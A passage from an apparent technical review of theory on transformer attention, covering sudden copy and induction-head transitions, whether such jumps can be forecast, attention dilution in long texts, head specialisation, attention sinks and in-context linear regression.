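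The hump comes from the exponential in the softmax. When all 25 tokens have equal weight, a small increase in the right token's score moves little weight to it, but the prior still penalizes the increase. As the token's score advantage grows, each further increase moves more weight, until the denominator becomes large enough to slow the gain. Moderate copying is therefore worse overall than either almost none or a lot.

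Copying is still imperfect just after the jump. The previous token has between five and six times the weight of any other token, but less than a fifth of the total. The same formula gives it a weight of about 0.36 at 800 sequences. This agrees with the attention patterns that Lavie and colleagues show, where copying begins to appear at 300 sequences and is much sharper at 800.

### What the trained networks confirm

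To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training set sizes between 1 and 800 sequences, with token vectors of 10,000 entries. They trained first with Adam and then with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to gradient descent. If Langevin sampling runs long enough, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its probability in the Bayesian calculation, whatever the starting weights.

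Both methods agreed closely with the predicted order parameters. In linear networks, $\hat c_1$ rose first and was then replaced by $\hat c_G$. In softmax networks, the copy part jumped and the loss dropped near 300 sequences. The largest deviations occurred in linear networks under Langevin sampling between 300 and 600 sequences, where the networks switch from pooling to copying and the theory predicts large fluctuations.

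The linear runs trained with Adam fell into two clusters with different final losses, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the cluster with the lower loss. They selected by loss, not by agreement with the theory, which is the right way to test a statement about the global minimum. But the published curves don't show what a typical linear run does. The Langevin runs are also a weaker check than they seem, because each started from a network that Adam had already trained.

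All the softmax runs reached the global minimum, so no selection was necessary. However, a network that starts near an even spread had almost no opportunity to get stuck in the worse minimum. By the formula above, the two minima coexist only between about 265 and 300 sequences. The only amount tested well inside that range was 275, where the nearly even spread is still slightly the better minimum.

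Longer sequences would be a harder test, because the formula implies that the evenly spread minimum persists until $P$ is of order $L^2$, far beyond the point where copying becomes the better solution. Between those two points, gradient descent could stay at the evenly spread minimum. Lavie and colleagues report that the drop in loss followed the predicted boundary over the sequence lengths they tried.

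### How the threshold grows with length

For long sequences (length $L$) and a small vocabulary (size $V$), the number of training sequences at which copying becomes the better solution grows like $L \ln^2 L$ with softmax attention. With linear attention, it grows like $L^{3/2} V^{1/2}$. Going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies $L \ln^2 L$ by 8.2 and $L^{3/2}$ by 8, so the leading terms predict almost the same growth over that range. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies them by 400 and 1,000, respectively.

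The full formulas give the following thresholds for $V = 5$, if the noise $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to the length:

| Sequence length | Softmax jump | Linear crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 320 |
| 100 | 1,850 | 2,660 |
| 10,000 | 665,000 | 2,680,000 |

The softmax formula is an approximation for long sequences, so at length 25 it gives 250, while the two minima actually become equal at about 276. The linear attention entries mark roughly where a gradual change begins.

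Lavie and colleagues describe the softmax advantage as a factor of order $\sqrt{LV}$, but this omits a division by $\ln^2 L$ that matters a great deal at any practical length. With $L = 10{,}000$ and $V = 5$, the division reduces the factor from 224 to 2.6. The softmax threshold is also independent of vocabulary size only when $V$ is small compared with $\ln^2 L$, which is 85 at this length. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, both thresholds grow like $\sqrt V$, and softmax's only remaining advantage comes from length.

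### Does a jump come without warning?

Lavie and colleagues conclude that whether monitoring an AI system can give warning of a transition depends on the kind of transition. Fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, and an observer could in principle detect them. A first-order transition, they write, gives "no precursor signal", which makes the start of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". If dangerous abilities arrived in this way, developers would have no time to prepare.

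The paper's appendix makes only the weaker claim that the order parameter need not have a smooth precursor. In the paper's example it does have one. The weight on the previous token in the nearly even solution rises from 0.040 with no data to 0.047 at 200 sequences and 0.057 just before the jump. The last value is over 40% above an even spread, a difference that averaging over enough positions should reveal. The drift shrinks as sequences get longer, to less than one percent at length 10,000. The stronger claim therefore holds in the limit of long sequences but is too strong for the networks in the paper.

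A jump can also be predictable without any signal from the network, since a formula for the threshold is a prediction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found an empirical rule of this kind. If each update uses $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, induction heads form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

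updates. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that means about 2,800 updates at $B = 16$ and 780 at $B = 512$. Larger batches bring the heads sooner in updates but later in tokens, about 410 million instead of 46 million. Predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986 over models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. In one set of runs, a tenth of all tokens were words that had already occurred in the passage, so the model could predict the next word by copying the one that followed the first time. Induction heads formed when copying gave the right word at least 30% of the time, but not when it did so 10% or 20% of the time. On natural text, none formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer.

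This rule predicts the same moment for every run with the same settings. To find a signal that distinguishes individual runs, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The moment when a previous-token head (copy head) formed predicted the order of the runs almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The copy head also formed before induction in public checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models, which other groups trained.

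Whether the copy head is a reliable early sign of induction depends on what else the head is useful for. In a language without repetition, where induction has no use, the copy head never formed in ten runs. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token directly helps to predict the next one. Copy heads formed in all ten runs on this language, even though induction could not, so each was a false alarm. Combining the copy head with an early behavioural sign of copying removed the false alarms.

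Howe's results show what can be predicted from the copy head, but not how to predict the copy head itself, so it could still form in a jump. Such a jump wouldn't make later abilities unpredictable, because an ability that depends on several components can be predictable from the first of them even if each forms suddenly. The components can also form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found two induction heads in one small model that formed several thousand steps apart.

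Howe and Aoyama and colleagues also follow networks during training. The jump that Lavie and colleagues describe instead appears between networks that have finished training on different amounts of data, as does the switch from position to content.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger only because of how they are measured, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Suppose a model must get ten tokens in a row right, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. Its chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.001 to 0.11 to 0.60, which looks like a sudden jump. A pass mark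 has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, while the pass rate jumps from 0 to 1 when the score reaches the threshold.

Other researchers replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks still began to rise only when the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the discontinuity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures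 of a model's output.

The choice of metric is unlikely to explain why copy and induction heads appear suddenly. Lavie and colleagues use two continuous measures, squared error and attention weights, and both change abruptly in the softmax networks. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures of induction, including the average attention that a head pays to the correct token, and all four changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy changed slightly later because it improves only when the correct token becomes the top guess. Schaeffer's argument would apply to the linear crossover, because testing whether the previous token gets more than half of the attention would make that gradual change look sudden.

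In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40 digits, and repeated this with hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the trained models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The groups remained separate under a continuous error measure. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but training only one model at each size could show a jump where a failed run was followed by a successful one at the next size.

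Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and training it further on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. A loss with two minima could explain the two groups of outcomes, but they did not test this. The linear networks of Lavie and colleagues also split into two groups, and the published curve is smooth only because it leaves one group out.

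## Finding the one relevant word in a long text

A copy head finds the right token by its position. Position doesn't help when the relevant token could be anywhere, such as a date the reader needs in a long report. A head then has to find the token by its content, which gets harder with every token added to the text.

### Dilution

Suppose the relevant token's score exceeds the score of every other token by $s$. In a text of $L$ tokens, its attention weight is

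$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + L - 1} .$$

Suppose the relevant token's score is higher than the others by $s$, and the other $L-1$ tokens all have the same score. The relevant token then gets half of the attention weight when $s = \ln(L-1)$, which is about 6.9 for 1,001 tokens and 11.5 for 100,001. The required lead grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but a trained head doesn't automatically produce a larger lead in a longer text. With a lead of 9, the relevant token has a weight of 0.89 among 1,000 tokens and only 0.075 among 100,000.

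Engineers counter this dilution by multiplying all scores by a factor $\beta$ that grows with the length of the text, so a lead of $s$ becomes $\beta s$. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, use a factor proportional to $\ln L$ once a text is longer than those in training. Attention still spreads out evenly if $\beta$ grows too slowly, but if it grows too fast, the highest-scoring token gets all the weight even when several tokens matter.

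Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that a sharp boundary separates these two failures in a simple model. Before rescaling, every token has a score of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token. Multiplying the scores by $\beta = \gamma \ln L$ gives each token's score with itself a lead of $\gamma(1-\rho)\ln L$, which equals the required $\ln L$ when $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below this value, the weights become uniform as $L$ grows and every token turns into the same average, which matters when attention layers are stacked. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention changes nothing. The model has no query, key or value matrices, and the "relevant" token is always the token itself. A second theorem lets the similarities between tokens vary within fixed limits, and the critical factor is still of order $\ln L$.

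### When irrelevant scores vary

In practice, irrelevant tokens have different scores, and in a long text a few of them will score high by chance. Physicists studied the same problem in the random-energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. It describes a material whose possible states have random energies, so each state's probability is the exponential of a random number divided by the sum of all such exponentials. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) points out that a row of attention weights has this form before training, when the query and key matrices are random.

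If the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, about $L e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ tokens have a score near $x$. Each contributes $e^x$ to the softmax sum, so together they contribute about

$$L\, e^{\,x - x^2/2\sigma^2} ,$$

which is largest at $x = \sigma^2$. Most of the weight therefore goes to the roughly $L e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ tokens with scores near $\sigma^2$. Among 10,000 tokens, that is about 1,350 tokens for $\sigma = 2$ and 110 for $\sigma = 3$. At $\sigma = \sqrt{2 \ln L}$, or 4.3 in this example, the number reaches one, and beyond that point a handful of top tokens share nearly all the weight. The sum of the squared weights, which is $1/k$ when $k$ tokens share the weight equally, goes to zero below the critical value and to $1 - \sqrt{2\ln L}/\sigma$ above it.

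Concentrated attention is useless here, because random matrices pick out arbitrary tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer networks on simple children's stories. Networks that started in the concentrated phase failed to learn, and so did networks in which all tokens had become nearly identical. The transition is exact only for infinitely long texts. In simulations with 1,024 tokens, it was visible but blurred.

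One can add a relevant token to this picture. Below the critical $\sigma$, the irrelevant tokens contribute about $L e^{\sigma^2/2}$ to the softmax sum, so the relevant token needs a score of

$$s = \ln L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

to get half of the weight. With 1,001 tokens, variation of $\sigma = 2$ raises the requirement from 6.9 to 8.9.

### Why the scaling laws disagree

The two calculations give different growth rates for $\beta$. It has to grow like $\ln L$ when all other tokens trail by a constant gap, but like $\sqrt{\ln L}$ when scores are Gaussian. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive both from one rule. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score is within $t$ of the highest score, including the top token. The critical factor is of the order of

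$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t} .$$

If $\beta$ is much smaller than $\Lambda$, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. If $\beta$ is much larger, the top token gets all the weight. The proof's only assumption about the scores is that the highest one is unique.

When every other token trails the top token by $s$, $N$ jumps from 1 to $L$ at $t = s$, and $\Lambda = \ln L / s$, as in the dilution formula. The rule also covers near misses. Suppose that in a text of 100,000 tokens, 19 trail the top token by 1 and the rest trail it by 5. The near misses give $\ln 20 / 1 = 3.0$ and the whole text gives $\ln 100{,}000 / 5 = 2.3$, so the 19 near misses determine $\Lambda$. With $\beta = 3$, the top token has a weight of 0.5. With Gaussian scores, the highest score moves further from the average as the text grows, so the required $\beta$ grows only as $\sqrt{\ln L}$.

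Near misses can also become closer as the text grows. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, consider one fixed query and keys that are independent random unit vectors with $d$ entries. The softmax gives comparable weight to keys within a distance of about $\beta^{-1/2}$ of the query. The number of keys in that region is of order $L \beta^{-(d-1)/2}$, which stays constant if

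$$\beta \sim L^{2/(d-1)} .$$

With growth slower than the critical rate, no single key keeps a noticeable weight, and the output approaches a local average of the keys around the query. At the critical rate, a few of the nearest keys share most of the weight in random proportions. With faster growth, the nearest key gets all the weight.

For $d = 3$, $\beta$ would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text. For vectors with 64 entries, the law matters little in practice if the keys point in all directions equally often, because only about one key in $10^{24}$ would then have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the query. But Bruno and colleagues show that if the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the sphere, the dimension of that surface replaces $d-1$ in the law. Trained keys may well occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. Bruno and colleagues see no contradiction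 between the models and read the different laws as evidence that the right scaling depends on how scores are distributed.

Measurements on trained networks support this reading. Hayase and Karakida fitted $\beta \propto (\ln L)^\xi$ in two settings. Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts two and four times longer than its training window, predicted text best with exponents of 2.5 and 2. For a small GPT model that learned its own factor for every length up to 1,024, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.46. The exponents they calculated from the attention scores alone were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the GPT model, on the same side of 1 as the measured values. The choice of exponent has a modest effect on the size of the scores. On the longest Qwen texts, an exponent of 1 multiplies them by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33.

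Because this analysis takes the scores as given, it can determine how sharply attention should favour the highest-scoring token, but not whether training will give the relevant token the highest score.

### Single-location regression

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, introduced a task in which each input has $L$ random tokens and the label depends on just one of them, at a position that changes from input to input. The relevant token is shifted along a hidden direction $k_\star$, and the label is that token's projection on a second hidden direction $v_\star$, plus noise. In a simple sentiment task, $k_\star$ might distinguish the one word that expresses the writer's opinion, and $v_\star$ might separate "wonderful" from "terrible".

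A linear model gives each position fixed coefficients, so it cannot adjust when the relevant token's position changes from one input to the next. With ten equally likely positions, no label noise and the token variance from Marion and colleagues' experiments, the best linear model has an error of 0.474, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero.

An attention head can score each token by its projection on a learned vector $k$ and read out the token's projection on another learned vector $v$. Marion and colleagues prove that when $k = k_\star$ and $v = v_\star$, the head's error approaches the unavoidable noise level as the dimension $d$ grows, provided that the number of tokens $L$ grows more slowly than $d$. They also prove that gradient descent finds these two directions, though it may flip the sign of both, which doesn't change the predictions.

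Three simplifications make the proof possible. An S-shaped function applied to each score separately replaces the softmax, training uses the average error over all possible inputs instead of a finite data set, and the starting vectors satisfy orthogonality conditions that involve the unknown $k_\star$ and $v_\star$. Random vectors in high dimension nearly satisfy these orthogonality conditions. In 30 simulated runs from random starts, training recovered both directions, but reliably only when the scores were gradually scaled down during training.

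The mark in this version is also very strong. With $d = 400$, it shifts the relevant token by about 14 along $k_\star$, while the other tokens vary by only 1 in that direction, so the head can easily find the relevant token once it has learned $k_\star$.

### What the softmax adds

Duranthon and colleagues study a harder version with a mark whose strength doesn't grow with the dimension. It raises the relevant token's projection $\chi$ on $k_\star$ by $\sqrt{\nu}$, while projections vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 1. A given value of $\chi$ is $e^{\sqrt\nu \chi - \nu/2}$ times as likely for a marked token as for an unmarked one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token $i$ is the relevant one is therefore

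$$\frac{e^{\sqrt\nu\, \chi_i}}{\sum_l e^{\sqrt\nu\, \chi_l}} ,$$

which is a softmax. A softmax head that has learned the right directions weights each token by the probability that it is the relevant one, and Duranthon and colleagues prove that no predictor can have a lower error.

Linear attention can't reproduce these probabilities. For two tokens and a mark of 3 standard deviations, the formulas of Duranthon and colleagues give an error of 0.15 for linear attention and 0.026 for softmax, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. With a mark of 5 standard deviations, the errors are 0.07 and 0.0003. The gap widens with the number of tokens. If the relevant token is the one with the largest projection on $k_\star$, linear attention has an error of 0.66 with ten tokens and 0.99 with a thousand, while increasing softmax's scores can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero.

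Part of the advantage comes from the division in the softmax. Suppose there is no mark and texts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best prediction is then the plain average, which softmax attention computes at any length, with an error of 0.39. Linear attention has to use one fixed multiplier for all lengths and has an error of 0.50.

These figures assume unlimited data. For limited data, Duranthon and colleagues rely on the replica method, which is unproved. Softmax still had a lower test error than linear attention in every case they tried, but it was no longer the best possible predictor. Training from random starting points reached the predicted errors, whereas training the tied model of Cui and colleagues often did not. One likely reason is that an evenly spread softmax already passes on a fraction $1/L$ of the relevant token. Training can use this to start learning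 $v$, and a partly correct $v$ then indicates which tokens should get more weight.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) proves that a similar sequence works in a classification task. Some inputs contain a weak signal of strength $\theta$ in a few randomly placed tokens, and the others are pure noise. When the weights start at zero, the first gradient step partly aligns the readout vector with the signal, and the second aligns the query. With enough data, the query points almost exactly along the signal or, if the step sizes are badly chosen, almost exactly in the opposite direction.

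Averaging all $L$ tokens in a text shrinks a signal of strength $\theta$ in one token to $\theta/L$ but the noise only to $1/\sqrt L$, so a linear classifier that uses the average needs $\theta$ to be much larger than $\sqrt L$. An attention classifier can reach zero error if $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln L}$. With 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt L$ is 100 and $\sqrt{2 \ln L}$ is 4.3. At a signal strength of 5, the averaging classifier would be wrong 49% of the time.

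The random-energy calculation explains the lower threshold. If the query points along the signal and scores have scale $\beta$, irrelevant scores have standard deviation $\beta$ and the signal adds $\beta\theta$. The relevant token dominates when $\beta\theta > \ln L + \beta^2/2$, or

$$\theta > \frac{\ln L}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2} .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sqrt{2 \ln L}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln L}$. The signal then only has to exceed the largest of the $L$ noise values.

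Barnfield and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears if a bounded S-shaped function, applied to each score separately, replaces the softmax, because the signal must then again be much larger than $\sqrt L$. Marion and colleagues' head succeeds with such a function, which is consistent with this result because their mark grows like $\sqrt d$, with $d$ much larger than $L$, and is therefore far above $\sqrt L$.

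### How several heads divide the work

A single query direction is not enough if the mark on the relevant token varies. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the mark is a random mixture of several hidden directions. In one example, the relevant token always has a component along direction 1 and a component of random sign along direction 2. The network averages the outputs of its heads, and the correct output is the relevant token.

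*Specialization of softmax attention heads* derives exact equations for training with new sequences at every step. All heads first turn towards the average mark, which is direction 1 because the two signs of direction 2 cancel. This takes a number of sequences proportional to $d$. After about $d \ln d$ sequences, the heads separate, some turning towards the positive sign and others towards the negative one. In a simulation with two heads and $d = 10{,}000$, separation took about ten times as long as the first stage.

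The delay arises because random starting weights have an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with direction 2. The overlap grows exponentially, so the time it takes to become noticeable is proportional to $\ln d$. If there are several hidden directions, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the one that varies most. Simulations and a heuristic argument suggest that the moment of separation becomes sharp as $d$ grows. This transition happens during the training of a single network, unlike the jumps that Cui and colleagues and Lavie and colleagues found.

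Specialised heads create a new problem, because a head that looks for one mark is useless when the text contains another, yet its softmax still distributes a full unit of weight. Take three tokens, of which the first is relevant. Head A gives them scores of 4, 0 and 0, while head B, which has learned the opposite mark, gives −4, 0 and 0. The combined weights depend on how the heads normalise their scores:

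| Normalisation | Relevant token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate softmax for each head, then an average | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Constant of 10 added to each head's denominator, average doubled | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| One denominator shared by both heads | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The added constant has little effect on head A, whose denominator is already about 57, but it reduces head B's weights. The shared denominator normalizes both heads' scores together, so head B's low scores receive almost no weight.

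If the mark can point in opposite directions, the standard softmax's error stays above zero however strong the signal is. Giving each head a fixed multiplier doesn't solve this, because the useless head changes from one sequence to the next. With the added constant, the error can go to zero as the signal gets stronger. The shared denominator allows the lowest possible error if there is one head for each possible mark. In a test with images of handwritten digits as the marks, heads with a shared denominator learned distinct digits, while ordinary softmax heads each learned a blend.

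Useless heads may do less harm in a full transformer, whose value and output matrices can send the results of different heads in different directions. The toy model has no such matrices and averages the heads.

### When no word is relevant

Sometimes no word in the text is relevant to a head. An ordinary softmax head cannot return nothing, so if all scores are equal, it returns the average of all the value vectors. Trained language models often put the surplus weight on a token with little content of its own, commonly the first token in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

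If the sink has a score of $c$ and a value vector of zero, it only adds $e^c$ to the denominator, just like the added constant in the table. A sink therefore allows a head's output to be close to zero without changing the softmax. Longer texts dilute the sink's weight too. A sink with a score of 9.2 gets 91% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens with a score of 0, but only 9% among 100,000. In the shorter text, the sink also raises the score a relevant token needs to get half of the weight from 6.9 to 9.3.

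Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, replace the softmax with a physical process that needs no sink. Each earlier token is an oscillator whose frequency falls with its age, and the current token is a receiver that may or may not synchronise with them. In the long run, token $j$ has the weight

$$\frac{K^2 G_j^2}{(K r)^2 + \Delta_j^2} ,$$

where $G_j$ measures how well the token's content matches the query, $\Delta_j$ is the difference between its frequency and the receiver's, $K$ is the strength of the coupling, and $r$ measures how far the receiver has synchronised. If $K^2 \sum_j G_j^2/\Delta_j^2$ is greater than 1, the receiver locks on, and $r$ settles at the value that makes the weights sum to one. Otherwise $r$ is zero, and the weights sum to that smaller quantity. For a single token with $K = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, a perfect match ($G =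 1$) gets a weight of 1, and a poor match ($G = 0.1$) gets 0.04.

Pasqualetti's *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) had already proposed an oscillator version of attention for low-energy hardware, but in that version the weights always sum to one. The formula of Arola-Fernández and colleagues is an approximation that becomes more accurate as the head gets wider, because it averages out interference between tokens.

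Arola-Fernández and colleagues trained small networks to return the value paired with a key, using lists that sometimes lacked the key. The receivers locked on when the key was present and stayed below the threshold when it was absent. In a counting task, the total weight increased with each additional copy of a token, as long as the receiver stayed below the threshold. A softmax without a sink can only measure the fraction of the text that the copies make up, but it is a weak baseline, because a softmax with a large constant in its denominator also has a total weight that grows with the number of copies.

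On ordinary text, most receivers locked on and some stayed below the threshold. The networks nearly matched softmax at the training length and kept their accuracy on much longer texts, where softmax networks lost at least half of theirs. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of abstaining, because the two kinds of network also encode position differently. In the oscillator model, a token's weight falls with the square of its age, so distant irrelevant tokens add only a limited amount however long the text is.

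## Inferring a rule from examples in the prompt

Some answers depend on every example in the prompt, so a model can't produce them by finding one relevant word. Given a few English phrases with their Italian translations, a language model can often translate the next phrase, although its weights stay fixed while it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning. An induction head can handle cases where the answer already occurs in the prompt. For other cases, theorists mostly study in-context regression, where the model has to infer a numerical rule.

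A prompt in this task contains $\ell$ examples followed by a query $x_q$ without an answer. Each example is an input vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise. The hidden vector $w$, called the task vector, is the rule. With $w = (2, -1)$, the rule is to double the first number and subtract the second. The prompt might list $(1, 0) \to 2$ and $(0, 1) \to -1$ and then ask about $(3, 1)$, where the correct answer is 5. Each prompt uses a different $w$, so a model can't do well by storing one rule in its weights.

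### One attention layer as one gradient step

Each example forms one token that joins $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the query token has a 0 in place of its answer. Suppose the query and key matrices read only the inputs and the value matrix reads only the answers. Linear attention then outputs

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{\ell}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q) = \Big(\frac{\eta}{\ell}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_q ,$$

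where $\eta$ is a constant set by the weights. The first form is a sum of the answers, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. The second form multiplies the query by an estimate of $w$, which is the same crude average of label times input that solved the teacher problem without attention.

Gradient descent gives this estimate too. To fit the examples directly, one would minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\ell}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

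At $w = 0$ its gradient is $-\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives the vector in brackets. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights that make a linear attention layer carry out this step.

In the example above, the scores of the two inputs with the query are 3 and 1. With $\eta = 2$, the output is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$, which is correct. The estimate of $w$ is $2\,(1,0) - 1\,(0,1) = (2,-1)$, also correct. This works only because the inputs are perpendicular. If the second example is $(1,1) \to 1$ instead, the estimate becomes $2\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1) = (3,1)$ and the output is 10. No step size corrects the estimate, because it points in the wrong direction.

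Long prompts reduce the problem, since chance overlaps between inputs average out. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to $\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Training can set the query and key matrices to correct for this by multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$. This correction is the same for every prompt, so it can't remove the overlaps specific to one prompt.

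Training produces this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, drawing new rules at every training step. Its loss was identical to that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions were nearly the same, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a standard Gaussian version of the task, the single linear layer with the lowest possible training loss implements one gradient step.

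### How many prompts the layer needs

Those results assume unlimited training prompts. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) calculated the error for a limited number. They dropped the weights that don't affect the prediction or that symmetry makes unnecessary, and merged the remaining value, query and key weights into one $d \times (d+1)$ matrix, where $d$ is the input dimension. The prediction is then linear in the entries of this matrix, so training is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Unlike in the tied model of Cui and colleagues, the training loss has a single minimum, and there is a formula for it.

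In the theory, the prompt length $\ell$ grows like $d$, because the task vector has $d$ unknown entries. The number $k$ of different task vectors in the training data also grows like $d$, because the tasks have to cover $d$ directions. The number $n$ of training prompts grows like $d^2$, because the merged matrix has about $d^2$ entries. With $d = 100$, this means hundreds of examples per prompt, hundreds of tasks and tens of thousands of prompts.

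The formula is simplest for very long prompts, unlimited tasks and a vanishing penalty. If $\tau = n/d^2$ and the noise in the answers has variance $\rho$, the test error is

$$1 - \tau + \frac{\rho}{1-\tau} \quad (\tau < 1), \qquad\qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau - 1} \quad (\tau > 1).$$

For $\rho = 0.01$ and $d = 100$, it takes these values:

| Training prompts | $\tau$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
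| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10,100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 11,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises to a peak at $n = d^2$, and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. As in the factored attention of Rende and colleagues, the peak comes where the model can only just fit all its training data. A larger penalty flattens the peak.

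More examples per prompt can also increase the error. If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, training prompts contain only weak, accidental signals in the directions that no task covers, and these signals shrink as prompts get longer. Without a penalty, the model still fits them, which takes larger and larger weights. These weights then produce a huge error on a new task that has a real component in one of those directions.

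Simulations at $d = 100$ agree with the formulas. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, and Lu and colleagues describe what a full proof would still require.

### Memorising tasks or learning the method

A model trained on only a few tasks might learn those tasks instead of a general method. Raventós and colleagues observed this in transformers in 2023. With few training tasks, a transformer made predictions as if every new prompt came from one of them. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions approached those of the best general method, ridge regression on the examples in the prompt.

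Lu and colleagues measure this by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For long prompts, plentiful data and little noise, the gap is close to $1 - k/d$ when $k$ is below $d$, and zero otherwise. With $d = 100$, it is about 0.75 for 25 tasks, 0.25 for 75 tasks and zero for 100 or more. The gap is 0.75 for 25 tasks because their vectors span only 25 of the 100 directions. On average, 75% of a new task vector's squared length lies outside those 25 directions, in directions that the training tasks give the model no information about.

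The gap grows continuously from zero as $k$ falls below $d$, so the transition is second-order, but it is sharp only in the limit of long prompts. For shorter prompts, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to $d/k$ when there are many tasks.

Below the transition, the linear layer learns which directions the training tasks span, and can also handle a new task that mixes the old ones. "Memorising" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what it does. A learner that instead stored a list of tasks and guessed which one each prompt came from would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones. Restricting the layer to familiar directions can be useful. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) solves a version in which all training tasks share a few directions, and finds a trade-off between accuracy on such tasks and robustness to others.

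Lu and colleagues also trained softmax transformers on the same data. All of them showed double descent, and the number of prompts at which a network could no longer fit its training data grew roughly like $d^2$. The fitted exponents were 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for a two-layer network with feed-forward parts, and 2.08 for a three-layer network with them. In the two-layer network, the gap between new and old tasks closed at a $k$ somewhat below $d$, so it needed fewer tasks than the theory predicts for linear attention. These networks reused a fixed data set thousands of times, and Lu and colleagues don't expect double descent to carry over to language models, which see mostly fresh text.

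### Rules that are not linear

If the hidden rule is $y = f(w \cdot x)$ with a curved function $f$, linear attention learns only the part of $f$ that fits a straight line. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that the rest acts exactly like extra noise in the answers. For $f = \sin$ and inputs scaled so that $w \cdot x$ has variance 1, the average squared answer is 0.432, of which the linear part accounts for 0.368. The remaining 0.064 stays in the error however many prompts, tasks or examples the model gets. The function $f(z) = z^2$ has no linear part, so the model learns nothing about the task.

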